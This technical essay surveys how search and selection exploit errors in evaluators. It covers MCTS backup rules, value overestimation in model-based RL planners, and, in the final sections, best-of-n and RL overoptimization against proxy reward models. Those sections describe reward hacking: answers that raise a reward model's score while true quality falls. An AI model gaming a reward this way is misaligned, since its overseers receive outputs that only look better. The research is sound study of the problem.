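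| Task | Simulations | Average | Power mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, success rate | 262,144 | 0.69 | 0.81 (p = 2.2) | 0.69 |
| Copy with 200 actions, reward | 8,192 | 24.5 | 36.0 (p = 3) | 27.9 |
| PocMan, reward | 65,536 | 32.4 | 53.3 (p = 10) | 15.0 |

In FrozenLake, an agent crosses slippery ice and moves in the intended direction only a third of the time. In Copy, the agent reproduces a string of characters. PocMan is a version of Pac-Man in which the agent sees only the nearby maze. Increasing the number of simulations in PocMan from 1,024 to 65,536 barely changed the reward when the search backed up the average or the maximum, but with the power mean the reward rose from 29.1 to 53.3. A competing method that uses a softened maximum reached 54.1 with only 1,024 simulations, so the power mean isn't the only good compromise between the average and the maximum.

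Dam and colleagues chose p by raising it until performance began to fall, so some of the advantage comes from having an extra setting to tune. They proved that, for any finite p, the search eventually finds the best action. But their upper bound on the error shrinks roughly as n^(−1/p), where n is the number of simulations, so the guarantee weakens as p rises.

Tran, Mai and colleagues (2026) extended earlier work in *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* by pooling the visits to a state that the search reaches by different routes at the same depth. They proved that the error at the root shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for any fixed, finite p. This error is the distance from the value that the leaf scores imply, so the guarantee doesn't cover mistakes in the leaf scores.

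After tuning, the pooled search used an infinite p, which is the same as taking the maximum, in four of the five test problems. The proof doesn't cover infinite p. A version without pooling did best with p between 1 and 3. Pooling may make the maximum safer because it gives each state more samples and so makes the estimates less noisy, but the experiments don't isolate this effect.

*HAVER* (Nguyen, Barrett and Jun, 2025) averages only the moves that might plausibly be best. It gives each move a margin of error that shrinks with its number of samples, then finds the move with the highest estimate after subtracting the margin. It averages that move's estimate with any others that are higher or that fall below it by no more than that move's margin, leaving out moves with far fewer samples.

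The benefit of averaging is easiest to see when ten moves are equally good and each has 100 samples with a standard deviation of 1. The maximum of the ten sample averages has a mean squared error of 0.027. Knowing in advance which move to look at and using only its samples would reduce the error to 0.010, while averaging all ten reduces it to 0.001.

Nguyen and colleagues proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, HAVER's error is never much larger than that of someone who knows the best move. If K moves tie for best and there are enough samples to rule out the rest, its error is about K times smaller. The maximum has no such guarantee, because a single move with few samples can make it very inaccurate.

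The published method uses wide margins. With ten moves and 100 samples each, the margin is about 2.6 times the standard deviation of a single sample, so HAVER averages nearly all the moves. It becomes selective only with many more samples or large differences between moves. Even so, it got higher rewards than both the average and the maximum at every search size tested in a version of FrozenLake without slipping. The proof assumes that samples of a move are independent and come from a fixed distribution, but in a tree the distribution changes as the search below that move improves. Repeated visits would also narrow the margin without reducing the error shared by a network's estimates.

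A third approach mixes the two rules at every step of a simulation. Khandelwal, Liebman and colleagues (2016), in *On the Analysis of Complex Backup Strategies in Monte Carlo Tree Search*, work backwards from the end of the simulation, and at each state they pass up

(1 − λ) × the highest estimate among the state's actions + λ × the return from below

before adding the previous reward. Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary averaging, and setting it to 0 uses the maximum at every level. They call these mixtures complex returns.

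They compared the settings on 12 problems from a planning competition, with 10,000 simulations before each action. To isolate the effect of the backup rule, they had the search try all actions equally often. With the best λ for each problem, the mixture significantly outperformed averaging on four of the 12. On the elevator problem, the pure maximum was best, and changing the backup rule helped more than replacing equal exploration with UCT's selection formula. A version that sets the weights from the discount factor, and so has no parameter to tune, never did significantly worse than averaging.

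Khandelwal and colleagues suspected that the best rule depends on how many good paths exist. To test this, they had an agent cross a 9×9 grid, losing one point per step, to reach a goal worth 100 points. They then added traps that ended the attempt with no reward.

| Traps | Average (λ = 1) | Mixture (λ = 0.4) | Maximum (λ = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.4 | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| 3 | 11.3 | 85.1 | 79.8 |
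| 9 | −1.3 | 62.2 | 67.0 |
| 15 | −2.2 | 24.1 | 31.8 |

Without traps, many routes led to the goal, and backing up the average gave the best results. With only three traps, the average performed worse because the many failed attempts outweighed the few good routes. The drop would probably be smaller with a selection formula that avoided traps after finding them.

*Monte Carlo Tree Search with Heuristic Evaluations using Implicit Minimax Backups* (Lanctot, Winands and colleagues) instead keeps two values for each move, the average result of the playouts and a minimax value from a handmade evaluator. The selection formula uses a weighted mixture of the two. In the board game Breakthrough, a program that gave minimax 40% of the weight won 82.3% of its games against the same program without it. A different, stronger program with the same weight on minimax won 67.8% of its games against a version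 of itself that replaced the minimax value with the evaluator's direct score of each move. Part of the benefit therefore came from the minimax backup itself.

### Minimax with learned evaluators

Strong programs have combined minimax with neural networks, so minimax cannot always carry a network's worst errors to the root. Silver and colleagues list several that did so before AlphaZero. Giraffe, whose network learned by playing against itself, played about as well as international masters, and DeepChess reached grandmaster level. Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020 and still searches with alpha-beta.

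*Study and improvement of search algorithms in two-players perfect information games* (Cohen-Solal, 2025) makes the broadest comparison, covering 22 games. It tests unbounded minimax, which has no fixed depth. The search repeatedly follows the line of play that currently looks best for both sides, scores the positions one move beyond it, and backs up maxima and minima. Each program had ten seconds per move, and all but the playout-based version of MCTS used evaluators trained by the same learning method. A win counted as 100%, a draw as 0% and a loss as −100%.

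| Search | Average result |
|---|---|
| Unbounded minimax, playing the most-visited move | −23% |
| Unbounded minimax, playing the highest-valued move | −34% |
| Alpha-beta | −54% |
| MCTS with a learned evaluator | −77% |
| MCTS with random playouts | −94% |

All the results are negative because the opponent, an unbounded minimax program, could evaluate several positions in parallel and these programs could not. When the minimax programs also did so, playing the most-visited move raised the result of unbounded minimax from 0% to 9%. Visit counts are therefore useful even when the search backs up maxima and minima.

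The results are evidence against the idea that learned evaluators always need averaging, but they don't show that AlphaZero would do better with minimax. Cohen-Solal left out AlphaZero's search because it needs a learned policy, which the other programs lacked. The evaluators came from Descent, a training method that Cohen-Solal designed for unbounded minimax, so they may suit that search better. The MCTS programs also differed in how they explored, so the backup rule may explain only part of the gap.

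Cohen-Solal also cites the record of Athénan, a program that combines Descent with unbounded minimax. Athénan won 48 gold medals at five Computer Olympiads, which are tournaments for game programs, and beat several reimplementations of AlphaZero. These contests compared complete systems, so they also can't show how much of Athénan's success came from its backup rule rather than its training method.

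Unbounded minimax probably copes with isolated errors because of the order in which it searches. An overrated leaf makes its line of play look best, so the program examines that line next and replaces the leaf's score with the scores of its continuations. Underrated moves are a bigger problem, because without an exploration bonus the program may never return to them.

Traditional chess programs also reduce the errors at the leaves before minimax can select among them. Stockfish, for example, searches through unresolved captures before it scores a position, because its evaluator is less reliable in the middle of an exchange.

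### When each rule is favoured

A simple model shows how much noise the maximum can tolerate. Suppose the true values of a position's moves are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation σ. Let m be the average of the largest of as many standard normal draws as there are moves. The best move is worth mτ more than the average move, so with equal visits the average is too low by mτ. The maximum is too high by

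m(√(τ² + σ²) − τ)

The two biases are the same size when the noise σ is √3 (about 1.7) times the spread τ between the moves, regardless of the number of moves. The maximum is less biased when the noise is lower than that, and the average is less biased when it is higher. If a single playout's error is ten times τ, the maximum becomes less biased than the average after about 33 playouts per move.

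The average is therefore the better choice for positions with few visits and the maximum for those with many, which agrees with Coulom's measurements. When visit counts vary widely across the tree, a sensible default is a rule that shifts gradually from the average to the maximum as a position's visits increase.

The maximum does better when only a few continuations succeed and the search spends many visits on failures, as in the grid with traps. In a two-player game, one strong reply can refute a move, no matter how good the opponent's other replies are for the program. Averaging over all the replies overrates such a move until the search concentrates its visits on the refutation.

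With a learned evaluator, more visits don't necessarily reduce σ. They help if the new positions have different errors, or if the search reaches the end of the game and gets an exact result. If the network overrates every position that a move leads to, the average and the maximum will both be too high, so changing the backup rule won't fix the error.

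## Does a more accurate world model solve the problem?

Plain search hurt play in the Atari experiments even though the emulator made no errors, so an inaccurate world model can't have been the cause there. A robot usually has to learn its world model, which makes the model an obvious possible cause when planning makes the robot perform worse, because small prediction errors compound over a sequence of actions. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Henaff and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the common explanation for why planning with learned models has often disappointed.

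A perfect model would also account for only a small part of each plan's score. Many robot controllers look three steps ahead and use the value function to estimate the return after that. If a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, its return is 100, and the first three steps contribute only 2.97. The model would correctly predict those three rewards and the state they lead to, but the other 97% of the plan's score would still come from the value estimate.

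### How value functions learn to overestimate

Q-learning trains an action-value function by moving each estimate towards a target:

r + γ max Q̂(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions available in s′. Researchers call this bootstrapping because the target contains the value function's own estimates.

Taking the maximum over estimated values introduces the optimizer's curse into training. Suppose the next state has ten equally good actions whose estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 1.54 too high on average, which makes the target 1.52 too high after discounting. This error then spreads to the estimates for earlier states, where new errors are added. If new errors of the same size arose at every state, the overestimate would level off at about 152. This is a worst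 case, because real actions differ in value and experience corrects some of the errors.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, identified this systematic overestimation as a main reason Q-learning often failed when researchers combined it with neural networks. The problem persists, and *Double Q-learning for Value-based* (2025) describes how bootstrapping from imperfect estimates can keep values too high throughout training.

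In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed a double estimator, which picks the next action with one value function and scores it with another. This fully removes the overestimation only if the two functions' errors are independent, as with the two-estimate remedy for the optimizer's curse. The target is then correct or too low on average, because the chosen action can't be better than the best one.

Robot controllers need a further change, because a robot can move in infinitely many ways and the program can't compare them all. It trains a policy network, π, to output an action with a high estimated value, and uses that action in the target. Many methods also train two value functions and take the lower estimate:

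r + γ min(Q̂₁(s′, π(s′)), Q̂₂(s′, π(s′)))

The minimum offsets some of the bias, but the policy network still learns to prefer actions that the value functions overrate.

### Similar models, opposite results

Chang and colleagues compared two methods that have similar networks and training objectives. TD-MPC2 learns a world model and plans with it before every action. MR.Q learns a similar model but uses it only to help its networks represent states, and its policy network chooses the actions. The researchers added TD-MPC2's planner to MR.Q and, separately, removed it from TD-MPC2.

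The planner searches over sequences of three actions. It starts with 512 candidates, 24 from the policy network and the rest random, and scores each by its predicted rewards plus the estimated value of the final state. It uses the best 64 to decide where to sample the next random candidates. After six rounds, it picks one of the best sequences, favouring higher scores, and the robot carries out its first action.

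The table shows six of the 17 tasks. Model error is the mean squared error in the predicted states, in units of 0.00001. The last two tasks use a different scoring scale from the others.

| Task | MR.Q: model error | MR.Q: effect of planning | TD-MPC2: model error | TD-MPC2: effect of planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, standing | 5.3 | −757 | 3.4 | +234 |
| Humanoid, running | 4.2 | −96 | 9.3 | +67 |
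| Hopper, standing | 2.5 | −28 | 21.2 | +236 |
| Walker, running | 3.0 | −263 | 4.4 | +158 |
| HalfCheetah | 5.4 | −8,395 | 15.9 | +6,502 |
| Ant | 4.8 | +166 | 11.5 | −1,901 |

MR.Q had a more accurate model than TD-MPC2 on 13 of the 17 tasks, yet planning lowered MR.Q's score on 16 of them and raised TD-MPC2's on 12.

The damage was greatest on Gym, a set of five tasks in which simulated bodies learn to move. Chang and colleagues scaled these scores so that random actions get 0 and TD3, an earlier method without planning, gets 1. Adding the planner cut MR.Q's average score from 1.46 to 0.67. On the Walker2d task, MR.Q's unscaled score fell from 6,039 to 169.

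These results show that a model's accuracy doesn't determine whether planning helps. They don't show how much a better model would help, because the researchers never varied the accuracy of one method's model while keeping everything else the same. The researchers also measured errors along the paths that trained agents took, so they may have missed larger errors in the unusual plans that a planner scores highest.

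*Beyond Policy Alignment* (Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias, 2026) cites a more direct test by Palenicek and colleagues, who used an exact model to add steps of reward to the value function's training targets. Each extra step helped less than the one before, and a version that used no model did about as well.

### Errors that the planner never tests

Chang and colleagues attribute MR.Q's losses to a mismatch in its training data. The planner chooses what the robot does, so the stored experience covers the planner's actions. But the training target uses the value of the policy network's action, which the robot may never have tried in that state. The value function then has to extrapolate, and the policy network favours actions whose estimated values are too high.

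Without a planner, an agent tends to correct an overestimated value by acting on it and getting less reward than it expected. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows how a planner can prevent this correction. Its example is a small map with two end points, one of them overrated. When it starts on the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always takes the best route, which earns a reward of 10. It never visits the overrated end point, so the error remains. When the planner starts on the right, the error leads it to the worse end point.

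That visit would correct the estimate, so the map illustrates a delay in learning more than a permanent error. Lin and colleagues argue that in larger problems, the mismatch between the policy and the planner can worsen the value estimates, which then widen the mismatch. Their proof gives only an upper limit on the difference in performance between the policy and the planner, so it doesn't establish that the difference actually grows. With γ at 0.99 and three steps of planning, the limit allows the difference to grow 66-fold in one round of training.

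TD-MPC2's value function overestimated the policy network's return by 15% on a simple hopping task, 231% for a trotting dog, and 2,159% for a running humanoid with 61 controls. Part of the difference between tasks comes from dividing the error by the true return, which is low when a policy performs badly.

Chang and colleagues instead compared the value estimates with the returns the agent earned when acting with the planner. Adding the planner to MR.Q produced overestimation on nearly every task. The overestimation was lowest on Ant, the only task where planning helped. TD-MPC2 also greatly overestimated returns on the tasks where planning hurt its performance.

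One fix would be to use the planner's action in the training target too, but each update uses 256 stored examples, and each example would need its own search.

Training the value function only on real experience doesn't remove the mismatch either. *Q-Learning With World Models* (Dong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to keep the model's prediction errors out of the value function, and reports that searching with the model makes learning more efficient. But MR.Q also trains its value function on real experience, and it still overestimated values once the planner was choosing the actions.

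### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Chang and colleagues' solution, MRS.Q, adds the planner to MR.Q and trains ten value functions instead of two. It uses the lowest of the ten estimates both in the training targets and at the end of each plan.

The ten networks should agree more closely about actions that the data cover well, so taking the minimum lowers the scores of unfamiliar actions most. If the networks' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest estimate is on average 1.54 standard deviations too low. This lowers an action's score by 0.15 points if the standard deviation is 0.1 and by 3.1 points if it is 2. Taking the minimum would not remove an overestimate that all ten networks share.

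The researchers tested the method on Gym, the DeepMind Control Suite (28 simulated control tasks) and HumanoidBench, a set of humanoid tasks that they ran with and without controllable hands. They divided scores by 1,000 on every benchmark except Gym.

| Method | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q without planning | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
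| MR.Q with planning | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

On Gym, MRS.Q's score depended heavily on the number of value functions. Going back from ten to two lowered the score by 0.63, and using five lowered it by 0.37, while using 20 did no better than ten. Keeping ten but taking the minimum of a random pair lowered it by 0.49.

In another version, the researchers kept the minimum in training but used the average of the ten estimates at the end of each plan. The Gym score fell by 0.33, so cautious training targets were not enough. The planner also needed cautious estimates when choosing between plans.

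MRS.Q included a few smaller changes, such as removing the random noise that MR.Q adds to its actions. Restoring the noise lowered the Gym score by 0.13. None of these tests changed the Control Suite average by more than 0.04.

Planning helped more on some tasks than on others. On the Control Suite, MRS.Q still scored slightly below MR.Q without planning. Chang and colleagues suggest that correcting overestimation matters less there because the tasks give frequent rewards and don't end early. On the humanoid tasks with hands, even unmodified planning raised MR.Q's score from 0.31 to 0.38, so the benefits of search can outweigh the bias it introduces.

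On Gym, the gain from 1.46 to 1.54 is small, with overlapping 95% confidence intervals, and training on one task took 53 hours instead of 10. The tests didn't include a version with ten value functions and no planning, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the planner. The humanoid gains are much larger, but there MRS.Q chose a new action at every step and MR.Q only at every second step, so planning may not explain all of the difference.

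### When good plans are too rare to find

Chang and colleagues also show that search can fail when both the model and the value function are perfect. In their example, an agent must take one particular action at every step to reach a reward at the end of a chain. Any other action leads to a dead end worth nothing. If each step offers A actions and the agent tries m random sequences of n actions, the chance of finding one that avoids the dead end is

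1 − (1 − 1/Aⁿ)ᵐ

With ten actions and 1,000 sequences, the chance is 63% for three-step plans and about one in ten million for ten-step plans.

Every score is correct in this case, so the failure doesn't come from overrated options, and trying more sequences can only help. The agent could also avoid the problem by looking one step ahead and taking the action with the highest value. To avoid it, practical planners draw some of their candidate sequences from a policy network and keep their plans short.

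### Training the policy to follow the planner

Another way to fix the mismatch is to make the policy network act more like the planner, so that the training targets use actions the data cover. TD-M(PC)², which Lin and colleagues built on TD-MPC2, trains the policy network to prefer actions that have high estimated values and that the planner was likely to take. This reduced overestimation on all four tasks they examined. A version that only imitated the planner did nearly as well on the two tasks where they tried it, which suggests that staying close to the data matters more than the exact training rule.

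Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) introduced BMPC in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*. Throughout training, its policy network learns by imitating the planner. They found that TD-MPC2's policy network kept up with the planner on a simpler running task but fell far behind it when controlling a running humanoid or dog. The value function estimates the return of that weaker policy, so the planner was scoring its leaves by the return a poor controller would get from there. Imitating the planner improves the policy, which makes its value more useful for planning. Stored plans go out of date as the networks learn, so BMPC regularly recomputes a small share of them.

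BOOM, the method in *Bootstrap Off-policy with World Model* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025), imitates the stored actions with higher estimated values more strongly. By default, an action gets about 2.7 times as much weight as one whose estimated value is one point lower. An overrated action can therefore still get too much weight, but only if the planner has tried it.

Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change more during training than the policy network's, which makes them an unstable target to imitate. MRS.Q also outscored all three methods on Gym and both humanoid sets. But it builds on MR.Q, which already scored 1.46 on Gym without planning, while the others build on TD-MPC2. Chang and colleagues also tried adding the minimum of ten to TD-MPC2, which is a fairer comparison. The row for that version below adds their reported gains to TD-MPC2's scores.

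| Method | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-MPC2, minimum of ten | 0.48 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| BMPC | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| BOOM | 0.61 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.23 |

From the same starting point, neither remedy is clearly better. The minimum of ten is the only one that improves every column, although its gain on Gym is within the margin of error. BMPC beats it on three of the four columns. All these agents trained for one million steps, so the ranking may partly reflect how fast each method learns. When Boyalakuntla and colleagues trained BOOM and TD-M(PC)² for three million steps, the two methods had almost the same average score over 13 HumanoidBench tasks (667 and 674).

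How closely the policy should follow the planner is a separate choice. In *A KL-regularization Framework for Learning to Plan with Adaptive Priors*, Serra-Gomez, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025) control it with a single setting, λ, which weights a penalty on the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the policy and the planner. At λ = 0 the policy only maximizes estimated value, as in TD-MPC2, and at infinite λ it only imitates the planner, as in BMPC. On HumanoidBench tasks with hands, TD-MPC2 scored 255 and BMPC scored 590, while λ = 1 scored 723 and λ = 9 scored 744. The confidence intervals are wide, but the pattern makes sense because a policy that only copies the planner can get stuck in early behavior.

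An agent can also combine the two remedies. Boyalakuntla and colleagues started from TD-M(PC)² and penalized the value estimate at the end of each plan when the value functions disagreed. They also changed the training targets and made the policy imitate successful episodes more strongly. The average score over the 13 humanoid tasks rose only from 674 to 702, with gains on eight tasks and losses on five. On a hurdles task, the score rose from 199 to 466, but only to 296 without the penalty. Results varied widely between training runs, so they are only moderate evidence that aligning the policy leaves some harmful overestimates in place.

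### Learning from a fixed dataset

An agent that learns only from stored records can't test an overrated action or collect the data that would improve its model. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls the resulting failure "model exploitation", in which the agent finds plans that appear to earn high rewards only because the model is wrong.

MuZero Unplugged learns from recorded data by running MCTS inside a learned model to produce training targets. In *Efficient Offline Policy Optimization with a Learned Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) point out that this search can move step by step into situations the data doesn't cover. Each prediction there starts from an earlier prediction that may already be wrong, and the value function then scores the result.

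Their alternative, ROSMO, looks only one step ahead. It estimates an action's advantage as

r̂ + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)

where r̂ and s′ are the predicted reward and next state. It then multiplies the action's current probability by the exponential of the advantage and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. An action with an advantage of 1 therefore gains a factor of 2.7 over one with an advantage of 0. ROSMO also imitates recorded actions that have a positive estimated advantage, which keeps the policy near the data.

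On Atari games, ROSMO reached a normalized score of 194%, compared with 151% for MuZero Unplugged. It reached 150% after one hour of training, while MuZero Unplugged needed 17.8 hours. The comparison shows that an agent can get more out of an imperfect model by relying on it for fewer steps. It doesn't show that shorter search alone produced the higher score, because ROSMO also adds imitation.

### Planner overfitting

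Arumugam, Abel and colleagues described this problem earlier in *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). They compare a planner that exploits errors in its model to a statistical method that fits the noise in its data. Their remedy is to restrict the policies the planner may choose from.

Let Π be the set of allowed policies, V(p) the true value of policy p, and V̂(p) its value according to the model. The planner picks the allowed policy with the highest V̂. Compared with the best possible policy, it loses at most

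(loss from restricting the choice to Π) + 2 × (largest gap between V and V̂ in Π)

The gap counts twice because the model might underrate the best allowed policy and overrate the one the planner picks. Allowing more policies can reduce the first term but increase the second. When the model is learned from a limited number of observations, the paper's upper bound on the second term grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of policies, much as the optimizer's curse grows with the number of options.

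The researchers restricted the planner by making it value distant rewards less, making it plan for occasional random actions, or giving it a simpler policy to optimize. They tested the first two methods on small random problems with ten states and two actions. The best restriction was moderate, and it became weaker as the number of recorded episodes rose from 5 to 50 and the model improved. With a perfect model, this planner would need no restriction, because it calculates every value from the model and has no separately trained value function.

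## What does best-of-n selection against a reward model show?

Best-of-n is easier to diagnose than a robot's planner, whose bad choices may come from its world model, its value function or the search itself. In best-of-n, the language model proposes complete answers, the reward model scores them as a value function scores the leaves of a search tree, and n sets the amount of search. There is no world model or backup rule, so if a larger n leads to worse answers on average, the reward model must be ranking some answers wrongly. Best-of-n is also less flexible than tree search, which returns to moves that have scored well, because it draws every answer from the same model regardless of how earlier ones scored.

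### Measuring the effect of selection

Other ways of raising a reward model's score have no n. Reinforcement learning, for example, changes the language model itself so that its answers score higher. To put such methods on one scale, researchers measure how far each one moves the distribution of answers, using KL divergence. If the original model gives answer y with probability Q(y) and the new method gives it with probability P(y), the divergence is

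KL = Σ P(y) ln(P(y) / Q(y))

summed over all possible answers. It is zero if nothing has changed, and its unit is the nat. A method that always returns an answer the model used to give 1% of the time has a divergence of ln 100, or 4.6 nats.

For best-of-n, the standard expression is

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

The winner's percentile, u, has density n uⁿ⁻¹, while the percentile of a single random answer has density 1. The divergence is therefore the integral of n uⁿ⁻¹ ln(n uⁿ⁻¹) from 0 to 1, which equals ln n − (n − 1)/n. When n is 16, this is 2.77 − 0.94, or about 1.84 nats.

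The expression is exact if no two draws tie, and otherwise it is an upper bound. If a model has only two possible answers, each with probability one half, selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats), however large n is. Long answers rarely repeat, so the expression is usually more accurate for essays than for one-word replies.

### The gold-model experiments

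Measuring how selection affects true value would take a great many human judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI, avoids this by using a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of people. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models, the proxies, learned from its labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. A language model then wrote answers to new prompts, and the researchers recorded the gold score of the answer that a proxy ranked highest for each prompt.

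As n increased, the gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, and scores measured from the average unselected answer, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where α is the initial gain per unit of d and β determines how quickly further selection stops helping. The square root fits the earlier result for normal distributions, where the best of n draws grows like √(2 ln n). Gao and colleagues chose the curve using values of n up to 1,000, then found that it predicted results up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

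The curve peaks at d = α/(2β). The following illustration sets α to 1 and compares two values of β.

| n | KL (nats) | Gold score, β = 0.2 | Gold score, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| 12 | 1.57 | 0.94 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1,400 | 6.25 | 1.25 | 0.00 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 1.16 | −0.84 |

Doubling β moves the peak from about 1,400 answers to 12. With the smaller β, the decline after the peak is so slow that 60,000 answers still give a better result than 16.

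In the experiments, larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size.

More training data also raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. New comparisons helped more than repeated ones. Four passes over 2,000 comparisons left the proxy's prediction loss at 0.684, close to the 0.693 of random guessing, while one pass over 8,000 reduced it to 0.655.

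A larger language model gained less from selection because its answers were already better without it. Increasing the model's size from 1.2 to 6 billion parameters hardly changed the divergence at which the gold score peaked or the gap between proxy and gold scores.

Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall in the gold score, but the rise and the fall each required much more KL divergence than with best-of-n. A change to the model can increase the divergence without affecting the score, so equal divergence doesn't mean equal optimization against the reward model. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold scores against proxy scores, the two methods looked more alike, though reinforcement learning had the lower gold score at first and reached a higher peak.

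Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to extremal errors, in which selection picks answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because the gold score would then keep rising with the proxy score. The experiments didn't separate this explanation from other kinds of error that depend on the answer's true value.

One of their examples shows how irregular the results can be for a single prompt. It used the question "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and a proxy with 12 million parameters.

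| n | Subject of the selected answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 to 1,000 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 to 10,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The best-of-10 answer is correct, and more search replaced it with worse ones. But the gold model also scored the pothole answer above the sponge answer, so its scores were also flawed. The experiments measure how far a proxy departs from its gold model, and any errors the gold model makes about human preferences are additional. The proxies and the gold model also shared the GPT-3 architecture, so their errors may have been more alike than those of a proxy and a person.

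### Later measurements

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and searched up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. The highest gold score that selection reached grew roughly in line with √(ln M), which rises by only 40% over that range of M. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. The results at that size clearly rule out fast growth but barely distinguish √(ln M) from ln M.

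The researchers derived this form from a simple model in which the true values of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. They proved that no method of selection can gain more than

σ√(2 min(K, ln(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence and p is the chance that a given answer in the training data is also a candidate for the new prompt. The first term limits what a search can gain even with a perfect evaluator. At 1.84 nats the limit is 1.92σ, and a perfect best-of-16 search gains 1.77σ. The second term limits how many good answers the comparisons can identify. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the amount of data. Since the divergence of best-of-n is close to ln n − 1, ten times as many comparisons would justify about ten times as many candidates.

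In this model, the best proxy scores each answer by its expected true value given the comparisons. With this proxy, the true value levels off once the data run out but doesn't fall, so the decline in real experiments must have another cause, such as high scores for answers about which the proxy has little evidence. The model also treats answers outside the training data as complete unknowns, whereas a neural network can generalize to them. The good fit therefore supports the formula more than the proposed mechanism.

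Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, used problems with known answers, so they needed no gold model. They drew 8,192 answers per problem from the language model Phi-3-Mini and used each of four reward models to select one. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with drawing a single answer. GSM8K is the set of grade-school problems described earlier, MMLU here means the math and chemistry parts of a multi-subject exam, and MATH contains harder problems.

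| Reward model | Parameters | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6 | −5.6 | +3.3 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1 | +7.6 | +15.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1 | +25.4 | +41.7 |
| ArmoRM | 7 billion | +13.1 | +16.2 | +21.7 |

With the OASST reward model, accuracy on GSM8K first rose and then fell below that of the unaided model. Accuracy on MMLU also dropped, but by barely more than the margin of error. With each of the other three reward models, selecting from 8,192 answers gave higher accuracy than taking a single answer on every task, though accuracy could have been higher still at a smaller n.

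### Heavy tails at small KL

Developers who train a language model against a reward model usually reduce the reward in proportion to the language model's KL divergence from its original version. The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that this penalty should stop the model from drifting towards answers that exploit the reward model's weaknesses. This reasoning assumes that a model close to the original can't exploit them much.

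Kwa and colleagues proved that this assumption fails if the scores of the original model's answers have a heavy upper tail. The average score can then rise by any amount while the KL divergence stays as close to zero as desired. The proof raises the probability of scoring above some high threshold t to c/t and leaves the rest of the distribution nearly unchanged. Each of these answers scores at least t, so together they add about c or more to the average. If the original probability of scoring above t was q, the cost in KL is roughly

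(c/t) ln((c/t) / q)

The logarithm measures how much more common the high scores have to become, and the factor c/t scales it down because only a few answers need those scores. With a heavy tail, q shrinks slowly enough for the expression to approach zero as t grows. The table shows the value of the expression for adding at least 1 to the average under a power law, in which the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³, and under a standard normal distribution.

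| Threshold t | Share of answers above t after the change | KL, power law | KL, normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 0.37 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.013 | 500 |

In the bottom row, the new model answers as before 99.9% of the time. If the high scores come from errors and the true values are light-tailed, the average true value can't change much, because the divergence is so small. The score can therefore rise without limit while the answers get no better.

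The theorem shows that such models exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think ordinary training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the score and the divergence. They also proved that weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of a light-tailed true value that has no upper limit.

Best-of-n can't exploit a heavy tail with so little divergence. In the bottom row, scores above 1,000 become a million times more common. To match that, best-of-n would need at least a million candidates and a divergence of about 12.8 nats, because it raises scores across the whole range and can't leave 99.9% of answers unchanged.

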